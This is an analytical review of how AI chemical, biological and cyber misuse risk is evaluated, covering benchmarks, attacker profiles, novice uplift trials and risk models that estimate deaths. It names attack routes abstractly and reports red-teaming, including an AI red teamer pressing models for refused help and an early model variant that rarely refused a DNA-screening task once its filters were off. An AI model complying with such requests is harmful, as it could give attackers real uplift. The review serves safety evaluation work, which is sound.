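For *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), researchers mostly from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio started from one route to harm, acquiring a hazardous DNA sequence. They wrote three tasks that match steps along it: designing DNA fragments, getting past DNA suppliers' screening and programming a laboratory robot. Each task has up to ten versions, but these differ so little that the suite is closer to a sample of three than of thirty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks don't cover every step on the route. They recommend that threat models draw on past attempts at bioterrorism as well as on what new technology might make possible.

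The models outscored the median human expert on every task they attempted. The experts had a PhD or equivalent experience and up to five hours per task, but averaged only 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. They made errors in both biology and programming. A biologist can do the robot's work by hand, so outscoring biologists at programming a robot doesn't prove that a model removes a step where attackers get stuck.

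Three of the eight models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, refused every version of the screening task. Refusing is the right result in a test of safeguards, but it leaves the models' capability on the task unmeasured. This missing data is a bigger problem because the two Claude models each had a perfect score on one of the other tasks.

Scale AI chose the content of DualChem by a different principle. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on laboratory chemistry that could serve legitimate research or misuse, depending on who asks. Chemists wrote the questions, PhD-level experts reviewed them, and US government experts helped define the scope and question types. Officials may know about threats that aren't public, but outsiders can't check how that knowledge affected the choice of content.

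The average model answered about 50% of the DualChem questions correctly, and the best about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry improved from about 32% to about 48% with help from an AI model. Models also did poorly at rating how serious a dual-use scenario was, and their ratings agreed only weakly with the experts'. A test maker who saves money by having a model assign severity weights may therefore get weights that experts would disagree with.

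OpenAI begins with the thresholds in its own policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of biological tests for the High and Critical thresholds, as well as some that are only informational. The new models already have the High rating for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out several exploratory tests that go further:

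- Bio-Probe measures whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- EUREKA-Bench measures whether the model can invent accurate new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology.
- A simulation by the company Sequitur Research measures how much of a laboratory project, with three harmless organisms, the model can carry out alone.
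- Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for existing and novel threats out of a version of the model without safeguards.

None of the first three tests contains a weapon. OpenAI's reason for EUREKA-Bench is that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. This is a sensible way to handle threats that can't be listed because nobody has thought of them, but it works only if creativity in harmless tasks predicts creativity in harmful ones.

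SecureBio also tested the new model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable across the organisation's biology benchmarks, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. That comparison holds for the skills in those benchmarks.

Most of these suites test harmful or potentially harmful tasks, but some also include harmless ones. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), 14 experts wrote 107 items, of which 46 are fictional high-risk scenarios and 61 are routine research. A model that refused everything would help with none of the dangerous items, and only the routine items would show that it also refuses legitimate research. The test makers could link each routine item to a published study in which the task would have been relevant, but they had no such record for the dangerous items, so they had to invent those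 scenarios.

### Who is the attacker?

A score on these suites is hard to interpret without knowing which attacker it concerns, because the same answer could be a breakthrough for a novice but already known to a state laboratory. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang proposes that test makers describe the attacker in advance by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. Those for money run from less than $1,000 to more than $10 million, and those for time from less than a day to more than six months.

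Zhang's survey of twelve company policies, as of April 2026, found that their descriptions of attackers varied widely. The company Magic described a malicious computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only "low skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for weapons or cyberattacks. Two companies could therefore seem to measure the same risk while assuming very different attackers. Test settings also depend on the attacker. Someone with a month and a large budget could try a prompt 100 times, so a test that allows five attempts would understate what that person could get.

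Researchers use the phrase "a small cell of homegrown extremists" to mean different things. Zhang cites Ackerman and colleagues for the example and suggests that such a cell might have little money but a high level of knowledge. In the Biothreat framework, such a cell asks basic questions.

| Suite or test | Items | Person or group it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Biothreat framework | 1,010 prompts | A range of attackers, from unskilled groups to states |
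| ABC-Bench | 3 tasks with up to 10 versions each | Compares models with experienced biologists |
| DualChem | 600 questions | Compares people with chemistry degrees, with and without AI |
| Bio-Probe | 21 experimental results | A researcher choosing which hypotheses to test |
| Sequitur's simulation | Work on 3 organisms | A user with an advanced, well-resourced laboratory |
| OpenAI's red teaming for novel threats | 2 experts | An attacker without specialised knowledge who is looking for ideas |

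The last three rows come from the GPT-6.2 system card and concern three very different people. The two pandemic experts were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialised knowledge might. They concluded that the model was weak at devising creative or novel biological threats. This is fair evidence about novices, who would also be worse than the experts at recognising a dangerous idea in the output. What a specialist could get from the model with detailed prompts is much less clear from this test.

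Zhang's six attributes describe what attackers can do, but not what they want or how many of them there are, so a complete profile still doesn't show how much weight an attacker should get. The tiers can also be combined in 12,500 ways, far more than anyone could test. The taxonomy is most useful for stating which few combinations a suite covers.

Companies could include that statement in their model reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, written in consultation with 23 experts. Under it, a company should explain the threat model behind each test and say which results, if any, would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent. The company should also give the number of test items, an example item, and either a human comparison or the reason it has none.

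The standard covers how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is. OpenAI wrote that it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift in the Sequitur simulation. This is the kind of clear, honest disclosure McCaslin and colleagues want, but readers still can't tell what result would have worried the company. The checklist also has no separate question about how the test makers chose their items, though adding one would take only a line. As it stands, a company could complete the checklist without saying whether the items represent common attacks, the worst ones or whatever a contractor had available.

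### Blind spots that experts share

The Biothreat framework paper raises the most obvious objection to its method. As far as the team knows, none of its members or participants has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases. The paper cites the argument that such tests work only if the evaluators are at least as good as attackers at finding harmful uses. Attackers may also be more motivated to look for unusual routes.

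Adding experts helps less if they have similar training and read the same literature. Companies also rely on the same experts. Major AI companies use ABC-Bench, SecureBio runs its own tests on unreleased models, and two SecureBio researchers who worked on ABC-Bench also helped to write the reporting standard. These experts are good people to ask, but if they have all overlooked a threat, several companies' tests may omit it.

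Ackerman and colleagues reply that experts who have spent years assessing biological threats probably know more about the history of biological weapons than most attackers do. They also meant the untrained query writers and the role-playing exercise to bring in ideas that experts would miss. Taking items from existing benchmarks adds variety too, though these items can leave out whatever the benchmarks' writers overlooked.

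Test makers could estimate how many threats they have missed by using two separate expert panels. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose one panel lists 60 threats, another lists 50, and 30 threats are on both lists. The second panel found half of the first panel's threats. If its 50 threats are also half of all threats, there are 100 in total. The two lists together contain 80, so about 20 are missing.

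This method assumes that the panels think independently. If their members share a background, they will tend to list the same threats, and the estimate will be too low. If the panels had 45 threats in common instead of 30, the estimated total would fall to about 67, and they would seem to have missed only one or two. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, and it is more informative when the panels are as different as possible. The Biothreat team already had at least three people writing queries for each task, so it could try this with its existing data.

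Outside reviewers might also notice omissions, but publishing a full list of an attack's steps could help an attacker. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the list of 117 tasks and the details of four of the nine categories, and offer the full schema to people with a record of AI safety work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in its report. The statement would be more useful if it covered the choice of threats as well as how the company ran the tests.

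### Possible attacks and probable ones

Experts who describe a worst case show at most that it could happen. They can always imagine something worse, so severity alone sets no limit on the number of test items. A suite could fill up with elaborate attacks that nobody will attempt, and readers could take a high score as a sign that disaster is likely.

A claim that a capability is present doesn't require a probability. Worst-case items can also reveal faults that a developer should repair even if people would rarely exploit them. When SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the outer layer of biological filters switched off, the model rarely refused the screening task. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The full product had refused throughout, so the flaw affected a backup layer, but it was well worth fixing.

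Severity can also justify caution while the evidence is incomplete. In 2025 OpenAI applied its High safeguards to an earlier product, described in *ChatGPT agent*, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The case for doing so depends on how harmful a mistake would be, and a worst-case test is relevant to that.

These replies don't support claims about priority or total harm, which need at least a rough probability of an attempt. They also don't justify ignoring frequency when experts know something about it. As the argument for including low-skill attackers shows, experts can account for frequency without a database of incidents by describing types of attacker and judging which are more likely to act. They could state those judgements explicitly and put numbers on them, which other people could then dispute.

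### Proxies and the real obstacle

Many biological test items are proxies, because test makers avoid asking a model to produce anything dangerous. A proxy can measure a skill accurately and still miss the step where attackers fail. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an attacker has a 20% chance of completing the first, 50% the second and 1% the third, so the chance of completing all three is 0.1%. A model that raises the first chance to 60%, a gain of 40 percentage points, increases the total to 0.3%. A second model that raises the third chance to 5%, a gain of only 4 points, increases the total to 0.5%. A suite that tested only the first step would wrongly rank the first model as more dangerous.

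Zhang cites work by Ouagrham-Gormley that identifies tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully put into words, as something that has held back weapons programmes. Multiple-choice questions test this skill poorly. Models' knowledge, as measured by WMDP, could therefore improve greatly without any change in what novices can do in a lab.

One remedy is to check the proxy against physical work. After testing models in a robot simulator, Liu and colleagues had an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, write code for a real laboratory robot. All three experiments succeeded, a higher rate than in the simulator, so in this case the proxy underestimated the model. A human assistant ran the code and sent back any error messages until it worked, which gave the model feedback it hadn't always sought in the simulation. But the experiments used a standard laboratory kit and covered only one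 step, so they don't show that the model could guide a novice through the other steps.

Reducing blind spots can make the problem with proxies worse. EUREKA-Bench can detect a general talent that might matter for threats nobody has listed, but that talent is only loosely linked to any particular attack. A question about a specific task in an attack is much more closely linked to it, but covers only a threat somebody has already thought of. A suite needs both kinds of item, scored separately.

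*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a preprint review of benchmarks, trials, safeguards and company policies, is mainly about the gap between benchmark scores and real-world risk. It also covers the work still needed to connect the two. Estimating risk from a benchmark score requires showing that the tested steps resemble the real ones, that people could use the model's help, that they would get through the other steps, and that somebody would try.

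Each of these links needs different evidence. Expert panels can improve the match between tested and real steps, and risk models can combine the rest with estimates of how often people would try. To measure directly whether people can turn a model's answers into completed work, evaluators can give novices the model and watch them attempt the work in a laboratory.

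## Uplift trials and the tasks they choose

In a randomised uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and both groups attempt the same tasks. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so apart from random variation, any difference in their success rates is due to the models.

The drawback is that a trial can include very few tasks. In a 2025 trial run by the research organisation Active Site, participants spent about 23,000 hours in the laboratory in total and attempted five tasks. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial, good staff were harder to find than money. Four people worked on the trial for over a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR reports for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions.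 Adding another AI model is easy once the participants are there, but each extra task takes more of their time.

Task choice therefore matters far more in a trial than in a question set, and designers can't balance common threats against severe ones. In practice, they pick one threat, usually a severe one, and then a few steps within it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

For its trial, Active Site chose the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They knew the goal of each task but had no instructions, and they had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Seventy-seven could use the leading models from Anthropic,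 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 had search engines, videos and online textbooks. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The other two tasks were handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA.

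| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

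Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with models and five without. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible both with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters and with models more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues expected far more people to finish than did: 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group. They chose the number of participants to detect a gap of that size. They estimate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

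The models did seem to help with parts of the work. People who had them succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This suggests that counting only finished work hid some progress, though the 21 results aren't independent evidence, because the same people took the steps one after another. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is a fair reading for the models and participants of mid-2025.

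### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

People disagreed about why the models hadn't helped more. Some blamed a lack of tacit, hands-on knowledge, which would hold novices back even with better models. Others thought the models of 2025 were not good enough. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published evidence for the second explanation from the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

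In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examine the DNA task. Before doing any assembly, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way of joining them. A computer can do all of this, so models should have been especially useful. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task, so most of the others appeared to have failed during the lab work.

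However, many had requested the right pieces along with others, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was up to 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

In the conversations, the models often gave wrong advice. The researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle poorly written questions much better. They expect a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

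As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, 25 people would have completed the task. That would be 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench. Assembling DNA was only one of the three core tasks, and few people produced a virus either.

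The trial still supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large advantage in completing this work. It is now much weaker evidence that a lack of practical skill will stop novices whatever model they use. A developer who cites the trial to show that its 2026 model is safe would be relying partly on mistakes that the earlier models made and its own model may not. But better advice does not necessarily mean that more novices would finish, so only another trial can measure the newer models' uplift.

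Even a large uplift in the laboratory wouldn't raise risk by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would about double.

### Trials with other tasks

A trial of computer-based biology tasks had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices about 210 problems from eight benchmarks, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with language models, or about three and a half times as high. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), a figure sometimes misquoted as the gain in accuracy.

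Part of this trial wasn't randomised. Ten people without a science background answered nearly all the shorter questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 participants, who could program, mostly did one long task each.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* introduces Amazon's method for testing planning and reports a trial with 527 non-experts. Each played an attacker in one chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario and wrote a plan. The scenarios fixed the weapon, the target and the budget, which was $7,500 in three cases and $75,000 for a smuggler of nuclear material. One group planned without the model, another planned with it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped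 with.

Amazon counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological scenario met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* also reports that experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level 69% of the time in the chemical scenario and 68% in the radiological one, so good instructions alone didn't predict uplift. After Amazon retrained the model and strengthened its filters, a repeat test found no material uplift.

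There has also been a randomised trial for cyberattacks, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) commissioned it to learn about attackers below expert level. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the uplift was not statistically significant, and that participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI.

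| Kind of work | Participants | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology | 153 | 5 | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Biology on a computer | 57 | About 210 | Over 17% correct with models, about 5% without |
| Planning an attack | 527 | 4 scenarios, one per person | Material uplift in one scenario |
| Cyberattack exercises | 157 | A range of challenges | No significant uplift |

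### Task, model or participant?

Both biology trials took place in 2025 and used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the date of the models can't explain much of the difference in results. Both also recruited novices. The most obvious remaining difference between the trials is the type of work, as one required correct answers and the other required living cells and working DNA.

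Results also varied by task within the computer trial. The largest gain was in designing DNA fragments, where the average score was 0.78 with models and 0.17 without, though only about 15 people attempted the task. In the laboratory trial, models gave bad advice on choosing DNA pieces that set participants back. Two tasks that would probably share a label in a catalogue can therefore give opposite impressions of how much models help.

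One task in the computer trial, a long virology exercise, showed no uplift. People without models scored 0.58 and people with them scored 0.53. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. Trial designers can therefore eliminate uplift by improving participants' other resources, even if the model and the task stay the same.

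Amazon's four scenarios are harder to compare with each other because some of the difference in results between domains may come from the participants. Those planning a chemical attack, for example, had to have taken a college chemistry course, while those in the nuclear scenario needed no scientific background.

How recent the model is seems to matter a lot in cybersecurity. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that by April 2026, AI agents had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. But their follow-up compared agents with humans and did not repeat the trial of people using AI as an assistant. The participant's role therefore changed along with the model, since an agent can do most of the work itself.

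New models also appear faster than researchers can run trials. Four came out during Active Site's eight-week experiment. METR suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict what people can do. It limits this proposal to releases that a company can largely reverse, because a trial might reveal a danger only after a model is in use.

The evidence on participants' skill is weaker. In the laboratory trial, prior experience with biology or AI didn't clearly change how much models helped with growing cells. But all the participants were beginners, so the trial couldn't compare novices with experts. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a hacking contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. AI was associated with better results for experienced teams and worse results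 for less-skilled ones. The teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Trial results can depend on participants' skill in using a model as well as their skill in the task. In the computer trial, models working alone often did better than novices who had access to them. A trial with inexperienced users can therefore underestimate how much the same model would help an attacker practised in using it.

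Task choice is the best-supported explanation for why uplift trials reach different results, because the results differ even when the models and participants are similar. The date of the model may now matter just as much, but separating its effect from the other factors would require repeating a trial on the same tasks with a newer model.

### From tested tasks to untested ones

Adding participants makes a trial more precise about the tasks it includes. It does little for the tasks it leaves out. Imagine a trial in which 150 people, half of them with a model, each attempt the same three tasks. The designers want to know the average uplift over a whole class of similar tasks. If the three are a random draw from that class, the standard error of their estimate is roughly

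$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{4p(1-p)}{m}}$$

where $k$ is the number of tasks, $m$ is the total number of attempts, $p$ is the typical success rate and $\tau$ measures how much uplift varies from one task to another. The second term shrinks as more people take part. The first shrinks only with more tasks.

The figures in the table are standard errors in percentage points, calculated assuming that half of all attempts succeed, that attempts are independent and that $\tau$ is 15 percentage points.

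| Design | Average of the tested tasks | Average of the whole class | One untested task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 people, 3 tasks | 4.7 | 9.9 | 18.0 |
| 1,500 people, 3 tasks | 1.5 | 8.8 | 17.4 |
| 150 people, 30 tasks, 3 per person | 4.7 | 5.5 | 16.0 |

Recruiting ten times as many people would make the uplift estimates for the three tasks very precise, but would hardly improve the estimate for the class. Spreading the original 150 people over 30 tasks would nearly halve the error in the class estimate with no extra attempts. Each task would then have only 15 people, too few to estimate its uplift precisely.

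Predicting the uplift on one particular untested task is even harder. If the first design gave an average uplift of 10 points, the 95% range for a new task would run from about −25 to 45 points. This range is optimistic because it assumes $\tau$ is known, and three tasks are too few to estimate $\tau$ well.

In a UK AISI workplace trial with four tasks unrelated to misuse, AI raised people's scores by 25% on average, but its effects differed between tasks. On a monitoring task, for example, it improved quality by 22% without saving time.

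Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in their trial to predict AI's effect on a task outside it. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They take this as a sign that average uplift is modest and probably below 2.6-fold. The estimate makes good use of limited data, but the designers chose the five tasks by hand. It applies to other tasks only if they resemble those five, and it is weak evidence about an attack that needs quite different skills.

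METR points out that the trial directly covered only the threat from novices who want to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. A trial of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to define. If designers choose tasks mainly because beginners can attempt them safely, trials will rarely cover the most severe threats.

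### Harmless stand-ins

Like many question sets, uplift trials use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Trials have an extra reason to do this, because practising the real task would teach participants a dangerous skill. Active Site used a virus that doesn't cause disease, a harmless strain of bacteria and an unrelated piece of RNA, and deliberately chose materials that didn't form one continuous process.

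This separation makes the trial safer but leaves out part of the difficulty, because participants didn't have to carry their own product from one task to the next, as someone building a real virus would. They also had a fully equipped laboratory stocked with materials, and the DNA task was simpler than much real work of that kind. Getting equipment and ingredients without attracting attention may be harder than anything in the trial, and a model might or might not help with it.

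Some of the trial's restrictions made the work harder than it might be for an attacker. Participants couldn't ask other people for help or study between sessions, and they had only eight weeks. A patient attacker could take longer, and one with a friend in a laboratory could ask for help. It is therefore unclear whether the trial's success rates are too high or too low as estimates for the real task. The uplift estimate could also be wrong in either direction, since a model may be more or less useful for the steps the trial left out than for the ones it tested.

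Planning trials avoid this problem by keeping a real weapon in the scenario, but nobody carries out the plan, so Amazon's experts had to guess how likely each plan was to succeed. For the radiological plans written with the model, they put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 23% or more, and no experiment could safely check that figure. Computer-based tasks have answers that researchers can check, but they leave out the physical work.

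Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, call uplift studies "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained" and conclude that they can't replace tests of the models themselves. Designers could combine the two methods by giving the same harmless task to people in a laboratory and to models as a set of questions, then checking whether the models' results predict who finishes. They would still have to judge how closely the harmless task resembles the dangerous one, preferably by asking specialists to compare the two step by step before the trial begins.

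## Suites and risk models that combine frequency and severity

Even a perfect laboratory trial would measure only one part of the formula for added harm. It couldn't measure how often people would attempt an attack or how much harm a successful one would do. Test makers can account for these two quantities before testing by dividing threats into classes, deciding how many items each class gets and setting explicit weights for the scores. Or they can test capability alone and then feed the results into a risk model, a set of linked estimates that turns a test score into a probability and an amount of harm.

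### Classes inside a suite

In *FUSE*, each danger domain is a module that plugs into a common testing procedure, so evaluators can add a domain without rebuilding the rest. The main module covers chemistry and biology and has three sets of items. Multiple-choice questions measure knowledge of the domain. Five-round conversations measure how well a model resists an AI red teamer that keeps pressing for help the model should refuse. Open-ended requests measure how usable the model's answers are when it complies.

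The developers split each set roughly evenly between biology and chemistry, but they counted the 18 finer classes only afterwards. These are some of the counts:

| Class | Knowledge questions | Conversations | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General biology | 1,936 | 11 | 64 |
| General chemistry | 1,533 | 2 | 0 |
| Chemical safety | 137 | 0 | 71 |
| Genetic engineering | 0 | 49 | 15 |
| Pathogen enhancement | 3 | 18 | 0 |
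| Delivery of biological agents | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Chemical warfare agents | 2 | 62 | 3 |
| All 18 classes | 3,773 | 298 | 200 |

The counts partly reflect which material already existed. One benchmark on laboratory safety supplied 84 of the 200 open-ended requests, which helps explain why chemical safety has 71 and warfare agents have three. If a model switched from refusing those three to giving perfect instructions for all of them, its average over the 200 would rise by only 1.5 points out of 100. Pathogen enhancement has no open-ended requests, so the average can't reveal any danger there.

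Reporting a separate score for each class would help only if each class had enough items. A model that refused all three requests about warfare agents could still comply with up to 63% of such requests, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. This bound also assumes that the three requests are a random sample.

FUSE reports knowledge, defence and usable harm as separate scores because they have different units. This prevents one kind of misleading average, but each score is still an average over classes. Claude Opus 4's defence score of 89.9 out of 100 combines 97.0 in biology with 82.0 in chemistry. In a cybersecurity module with 16 scenarios, GPT-4o averaged 61.2, but it scored 100 on several scenarios, including stealing data, and 35 on three kinds of web attack.

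FUSE also multiplies a frequency by a severity to get "expected harm", but it defines frequency as how often the model complies with a request and severity as how complete and practical its answer is. Neither depends on how many people would attempt the attack or how many would die. Answers about an irritant and a nerve agent could get the same severity score if they were equally complete and practical.

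AILuminate, a general safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers a much broader domain, with twelve hazard categories ranging from defamation and hate speech to indiscriminate weapons. A simple average over so many categories can hide a weakness in one of them. If a model gave unsafe answers to 12% of the weapons prompts and to none of the others, and each category counted equally, its overall rate would be 1%. AILuminate publishes results for each hazard as well as an overall grade, so a reader can find the weak category. But the results measure how often a model answers unsafely, and readers must decide for themselves how much worse an unsafe answer about weapons is than one about defamation.

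### From a test result to expected deaths

A risk model makes that decision explicit. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, models a single threat, in which an individual or a group of up to five engineers a virus and causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The model starts from a hypothetical randomised trial in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months from 1% to 11%. In this scenario, AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory.

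Righetti multiplies six quantities to get from there to deaths per year. The calculation covers three groups of potential attackers: about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. These are the estimates for the graduates:

| Quantity | Today (90% range) | With the AI | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the degree and enough money | 20 million (10–40 million) | Same | US education and wealth data, scaled up to the world |
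| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 1% (0.1–4%) | 11% | Expert estimates; a trial for the AI case |
| Share of those who would get past practical obstacles | 26% (10–70%) | Same | Records of past plots, a survey and judgement |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million (0.003–0.3) | 0.06 per million | Past cases and rates of other violence |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | Same | Mostly private conversations with experts |
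| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | Same | Records of natural epidemics |

Across all three groups, the AI raises the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and deaths per year from 2,000 to 14,000, assuming no new safeguards. The 90% ranges for deaths per year are very wide, at 146 to 35,000 today and about 1,200 to 305,000 with the AI.

Only about a third of the increase comes from the laboratory trial. If only the graduates' laboratory success changes, multiplying the central estimates for each group gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.47%, up from 0.16%. The rest of the rise, to about 1.1%, comes from Righetti's assumptions that such an AI would also double the PhDs' success in the laboratory, raise other people's tenfold, and double the share of people without PhDs who try. The trial didn't measure these effects. The assumptions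 are reasonable guesses, and Righetti warns that ignoring such interactions could lead to a large underestimate.

The figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are also medians from a simulation, although Righetti calls them expected deaths. The average is the right figure for a claim about total harm, and it is much higher than the median when a few very bad outcomes dominate the total. If the simulated results roughly follow a log-normal distribution, the average for the AI scenario would be near 60,000.

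Active Site's 2025 experiment is close to the test Righetti describes. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for uplift on its core tasks was below the 10 percentage points in the scenario, so mid-2025 models probably fell short of this threshold on those stand-in tasks.

### How far the experts disagree

The attempt rate is among the weakest numbers in the model. Righetti found roughly two cases in the past 30 years of people who might have switched to an epidemic virus if they could, which suggests about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Attempts to assassinate US presidents, another rare form of violence, suggest a rate of about 0.1 per million. In a survey, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) gave estimates for graduates ranging from 0.01 to 100 per million. Righetti, who thought some respondents had misread the question,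 treated the survey as an upper bound.

Public records may not be enough to establish how often people attempt attacks. They show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that people form such plans more than ten times a year. Attempts can also surge. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026).

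The same Forecasting Research Institute survey also asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely a graduate would be to make the virus. The median estimates were 0.8% after three months of work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year, though individual estimates again spanned several orders of magnitude. Answers on whether a known virus design could cause an epidemic split into two clusters, one high and one low. Righetti reasons that, because few attackers are likely to persist for a year, an AI would have to help people within their first few months to change the total much.

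Six experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the finished model. Each gave a low and a high estimate for every quantity, saw what these implied, and could override the result with an overall judgement. They later read each other's reasoning and could revise their answers. Their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 8,000 in the AI scenario, compared with Righetti's 14,000. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates, which makes this agreement weaker support. Some pairs of reviewers also gave 90% ranges that didn't overlap.

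Their uncertainty grew at each step from making a virus to causing deaths. The typical range covered about a factor of ten for the number of people able to make a virus, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths. A better capability test could narrow the first range, but most of the uncertainty comes from the later steps.

### Cyberattacks and simulated experts

Cyberattacks are common enough that a risk model can start from real losses. SaferAI built nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covering attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage in dollars. SaferAI favoured scenarios that were historically common, realistic and likely to involve uplift. Severity was not one of the criteria,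 so the selection could leave out a rare but very costly attack before anyone estimated its cost.

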